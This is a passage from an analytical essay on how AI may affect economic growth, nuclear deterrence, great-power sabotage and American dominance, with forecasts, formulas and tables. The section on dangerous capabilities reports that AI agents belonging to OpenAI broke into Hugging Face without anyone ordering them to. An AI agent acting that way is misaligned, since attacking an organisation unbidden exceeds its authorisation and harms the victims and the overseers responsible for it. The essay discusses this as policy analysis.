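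National statistics show no clear effect either. Output per hour in American business grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures are very noisy. Growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That is slightly below the average of 2.2 percent since late 2019, but above the 1.5 percent average from 2007 to 2019 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

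The clearest economic effects of AI so far come from building it rather than using it. Carollo and colleagues find that data centres have raised the price of memory chips enough to affect overall inflation. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record.

Slow technological change has therefore ended in AI research and probably in programming, but not yet in most people's lives. AI may have changed war more than the rest of the economy, since some drones in Ukraine use it to steer the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts their radio link. Cowen was right in 2023 that AI would advance quickly. Whether it will produce radical change depends on what happens after the models are released.

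### How much growth to expect

Cowen expects AI to raise growth only modestly. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point a year. His estimate in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (February 2025) was half a point, which he called "very much a guess". In a conference talk in May 2026, he forecast that AI would raise American growth from 2 to 2.5 percent (Lichtenberg, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, 2026). The conference's summary, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), attributes the limited effect to "human bottlenecks".

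One limit on growth from AI is the size of the sectors that change slowly. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI would not bring growth of 20 percent or more, Cowen estimated that government, health care, education and nonprofits make up about half of the American economy. If that half keeps growing at 2 percent, the other half must grow at 3 percent to bring the total to 2.5, and at 18 percent to bring it to 10. The required rate would then rise over time, because as computers and software get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on nurses and teachers, and the slow half becomes a larger share of the economy. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

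Steps that AI can't speed up are another bottleneck. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but regulators can approve only as many as before, patients get no more drugs. Cowen also argues that the rise of China, India and South Korea added a huge number of educated people to the world economy without raising American growth, which was higher in the 1960s. That comparison is less convincing, because many of those people were helping their own countries catch up, and American growth might have slowed even more without them.

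Cowen's forecast fits poorly with his claim that radical technological change is back. Official total factor productivity growth fell by about 1.2 percentage points after 1973, so the half point he forecasts would recover less than half of the loss. He could answer that GDP misses much of what will change, such as the status of lawyers and consultants, which he expects to fall. But most of the evidence that technology changed slowly after 1970 is productivity data, and by that measure he forecasts only a partial recovery.

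In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread over decades. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work, and they think the last step will continue to limit how fast AI spreads, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by METR's findings on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The strongest reply is that AI may need less reorganisation than electricity did, because an AI agent can use the software a firm already has, whereas factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors.

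The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that an economy can build more machines but can't manufacture more workers. Suppose output depends on technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L) in the standard way, with capital's share of costs at 0.38:

output = A × K^0.38 × L^0.62

If capital doubles and labour stays the same, output rises by only 30 percent. If AI can do everything workers do, doubling the number of computers also doubles labour, and output doubles. Some of that output then pays for more computers and more research, which raises A as well. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy uses this feedback to argue that world growth of at least 30 percent a year is plausible this century.

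William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that AI systems' total research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Political institutions might not speed up to match. If everything in the Cold War had happened ten times faster, Kennedy would have had about 31 hours to resolve the Cuban missile crisis instead of 13 days.

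Both arguments depend on AI doing nearly all the work. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to show that automating most tasks is very different from automating all of them. If AI instantly does a share a of a project and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

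1 ÷ (1 − a)

If AI does half the work instantly, the project takes half as long. If it does 90 percent instantly, the project goes ten times faster, and further improvement at that 90 percent can't speed it up any more. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic matches the first case. The remaining work could be the judgment tasks that models still do badly.

American officials also disagree about the size of the effect. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh told a November 2026 conference that AI could hold growth "substantially higher than the long-run average", according to Rugaber. His vice chair, Philip Jefferson, expects gains to come "substantially but gradually", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*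 notes that credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by about a factor of ten.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, or just under half a point a year, which is very close to Cowen's figure. They expect output to rise by only 0.8 percent because they also expect their firms to employ fewer people. Half a point a year looks like a reasonable forecast for the next few years, but it is much less useful for the 2040s because it assumes that people will still be the bottleneck.

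### One country outgrowing the rest

Growth matters for security mainly when countries grow at different rates. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. If one then grows at a rate g and the other at 2 percent, the ratio between them after n years is

((1 + g) ÷ 1.02)^n

| Growth of the faster country | Its size relative to the other after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.05 | 1.16 |
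| 3% | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| 5% | 1.34 | 2.39 |
| 10% | 2.13 | 9.6 |

At Cowen's rate, a country that alone benefits from AI ends up 16 percent ahead after 30 years. Ordinary budget decisions can matter more. China's military spending grew by 46 percent relative to America's between 2016 and 2025, without explosive growth. With 10 percent annual growth, the faster country ends up nearly ten times larger after 30 years, a wider lead than the United States ever had over the Soviet Union. At Davidson's 30 percent, its lead would exceed eleven to one after a decade.

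A moderate gap in growth can also be enough if it lasts. The Economic Report of the President, in the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares AI with the Great Divergence, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. On Maddison's figures, British output per person grew about 1.5 points a year faster than China's between 1820 and 1870, so Britain went from three times China's level to six times. That growth gap is three times the one Cowen's half point would create.

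The prospect of one country gaining a large lead in AI could cause a war before it had that lead. In 1941 the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which had reserves for perhaps two years. Japanese leaders attacked partly because they expected to be weaker if they waited. A country without access to the best AI chips might reason the same way. However, it would face a nuclear-armed rival, and its navy could still sail during a chip shortage, whereas Japan's needed oil.

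The main objection is that a lead in AI may not last long enough to produce such gaps. Once obtained, a trained model is far easier to copy than a steelworks, and if Ding is right about diffusion, the first country to develop a technology does not always gain the most from it. A tenfold gap would open only if one country kept its methods secret, or denied others the computers to run them, for decades. If several countries grew at 10 percent, technology would change radically without much effect on the balance of power.

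### Finding and disabling nuclear weapons

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping one side find the weapons the other would use to retaliate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making arsenals easier to destroy. AI could make them even more vulnerable by combining satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and underwater sound faster than human analysts can.

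A first strike has to be almost perfect. If a country hides 100 mobile launchers and an attacker can destroy each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is p^100.

- At p = 0.95, the chance is 0.6 percent, and five launchers survive on average.
- At p = 0.99, the chance is 37 percent, and one survives on average.

The defender can also build more launchers. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 launchers has only a 5 percent chance of destroying them all. This would help explain why China is expanding its arsenal, though it may also have other reasons.

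Physical limits protect the defender too. A missile from another continent takes half an hour to arrive, and a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour moves 25 kilometres in that time, so the attacker must keep tracking it. A quiet submarine may produce no signal that a distant sensor can separate from the noise of the sea, and better software can't recover a signal that never reached the sensor. For reasons like these, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani conclude in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to overturn deterrence.

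A cyber attack is more worrying because it could break the assumption that each launcher survives or fails independently. If an intruder disabled the network that carries launch orders, 300 launchers might offer no more protection than 100. But an attacker could hardly test such a weapon on a rival's real system without revealing it, and few leaders would risk their cities on untested software. Missile crews may also have backup ways of receiving orders.

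Deterrence could become less stable even if no country acquires the ability to destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike. A government that fears losing its weapons or communications might prepare to launch on the first warning, or let junior commanders decide whether to launch. That would make false alarms like those of 1979 and 1983 more dangerous. The recent American and Chinese statements on human control of nuclear weapons address part of this problem, but they don't reassure a government that fears its submarines can be found.

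### Sabotage before a rival pulls ahead

A government that believes in explosive growth may try to stop a rival from achieving it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power could safely let another gain sole control of AI far more capable than people, so each would sabotage the other's attempt. The options range from spying and covert cyber attacks on a training run to bombing data centres. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could deter a reckless race, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack.

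Whether sabotage makes sense for a government depends on four estimates. Let p be the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive advantage, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, L the loss if the rival succeeds, and C the expected cost of retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

s × p × L > C

If sabotage works half the time and the rival has a 20 percent chance of a decisive advantage, L must be more than ten times C. If the attacker believes the chance is 80 percent, L only needs to be more than two and a half times C. A mistaken belief that explosive growth is near could therefore be as dangerous as a correct one.

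In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast mutual sabotage with nuclear deterrence. A missile attack is unmistakable, but a laboratory can make a breakthrough without any clear outward sign, and there is no agreement on how much progress should trigger a response. Sabotage may also achieve little, because researchers can restore a damaged model from a backup, move to another data centre and keep whatever they have learned. A foreign government that read the published, redacted version of METR's report on Anthropic, for example, would learn that AI was speeding up research but not what might slow it down.

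The history of attacks on nuclear programmes suggests that great powers are fairly unlikely to bomb each other's data centres. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and American aircraft struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of these targets could retaliate on a comparable scale. The Kennedy administration considered an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963, and Soviet officials raised the idea with Americans in 1969, but neither government went ahead. Spying and small-scale hacking between the United States and China seem much more likely than an air raid on a data centre, but there is a danger that the victim might mistake them for preparation for a raid.

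### Dangerous capabilities in weaker hands

AI could also help non-state groups build weapons of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine 100 million of the world's best researchers working on a biological weapon. If anyone could use AI to do such research, it would weaken states' monopoly on mass destruction, and deterrence would work poorly against a group with no territory to threaten.

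Expertise is only one of the obstacles attackers face. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 killed no one. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have. An AI adviser might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, but it could not have done the laboratory work. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their software or design vaccines.

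The incidents of 2026 are limited evidence for this danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The break-in shows that AI agents can attack a real organisation without anyone ordering them to. But the agents belonged to one of the richest AI developers, so the attack does not show what a small criminal group could do. The attack would be more relevant if freely downloadable models reached the same level.

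An attack by a small group would threaten Americans' safety more directly than it would threaten American power. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and led to two long wars, yet the United States remained the only superpower. Such an attack could lead to a great-power war if a government blamed the wrong state, or if the attack gave it a reason to act on an existing quarrel. In 1914 a few young conspirators in Sarajevo gave Austria-Hungary such a reason.

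### AI as a support for American dominance

Cowen and Aschenbrenner both think AI could prolong American dominance instead of ending it. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) hopes that it will extend American hegemony "just a bit more". Aschenbrenner goes further and thinks whoever leads in AI may be able to dominate the world. He believes that building safe AI that is more capable than people depends on American hegemony, because an American lead would leave time for safety work and a close race would not. His argument works only if the United States can control the AI it builds, and in 2023 he thought researchers were not on track to learn how.

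The claim has a plausible mechanism, since AI could raise American growth, improve American weapons and give allies another reason to stay close to Washington. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) compares the possible military effect with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a lead of twenty or thirty years in weapons and sensors allowed the American-led coalition to defeat a large Iraqi army with few losses. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a small lead in AI could have a similar effect.

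The American lead in models is real but short. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If that lag still holds and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leading American model can handle tasks almost four times as long as its Chinese rival. The same lag would mean a larger gap in capability if progress sped up, and would hardly matter if progress slowed.

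The United States has a bigger advantage in chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that it had about 75 percent of the computing power in the paper's dataset and China 15 percent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so these shares are approximate. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, from selling them to China. However, China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and data centres need a great deal of it.

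The evidence on adoption is mixed. American workers report using generative AI more than workers in the other countries surveyed for a Brookings paper, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). But the International Federation of Robotics reports that China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so AI that can control machines might spread faster there. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who use AI choose open models, many of which are Chinese. But open models' share is growing quickly on services that help heavy users find the cheapest option. If foreign firms and governments also adopt open models, the United States could lead in research and still lose influence over what the rest of the world uses.

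"Just a bit more" seems about right if AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth. At market exchange rates, the American economy is about 1.6 times the size of China's. If China grows at 4 percent a year, the United States grows at 2 percent, and the exchange rate doesn't change, China catches up in about 24 years. If AI raises American growth to 2.5 percent and doesn't affect China's, catching up takes about 32 years. If both countries get the extra half point, the United States gains almost no time.

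Faster growth would also make the American security order easier to pay for. Cowen argues that an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would keep the $39 trillion federal debt manageable. That debt is roughly 1.2 times GDP, so the extra growth would slow the rise in the debt ratio by about 0.6 percent of GDP a year, or a fifth of US military spending. It would not balance the budget, and higher interest rates could cancel the gain.

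American AI dominance also depends on the alliances it is supposed to strengthen. American companies design the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them with Dutch and Japanese equipment, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. Export controls on China work only if these governments cooperate. Yet Trump threatened the Netherlands and other countries with tariffs over Greenland in January 2026. A better model also does not make Washington more willing to defend other countries, and if the United States felt secure behind a lead in AI, it might see less need for allies.

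### Speed and spread

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI improves and how widely its benefits spread. In the table, diffusion is narrow if a few firms in one country keep most of the gains, and wide if rival countries and most industries share them. In late 2026 progress is fast by most measures, but use within the American economy is still fairly narrow. Chinese models are close enough behind American ones that neither country has the gains to itself.

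| AI progress | Diffusion | Slow technological change | American security order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Narrow | Continues for most people, while software and a few other industries change | Little effect from AI, with a few extra years of economic lead if the United States keeps the gains |
| Slow | Wide | Ends gradually, over decades, as AI spreads the way electricity did | Largely unaffected by AI unless one country uses it much better than its rivals |
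| Fast | Narrow | Ends first in the leading country, perhaps in weapons before daily life | Lasts much longer if the United States leads and rivals accept it, but the risk of sabotage or preventive war is highest; probably ends if China leads |
| Fast | Wide | Ends in most countries within a generation | American lead shrinks and small groups become more dangerous, while peace between great powers depends on hidden nuclear forces staying hidden |
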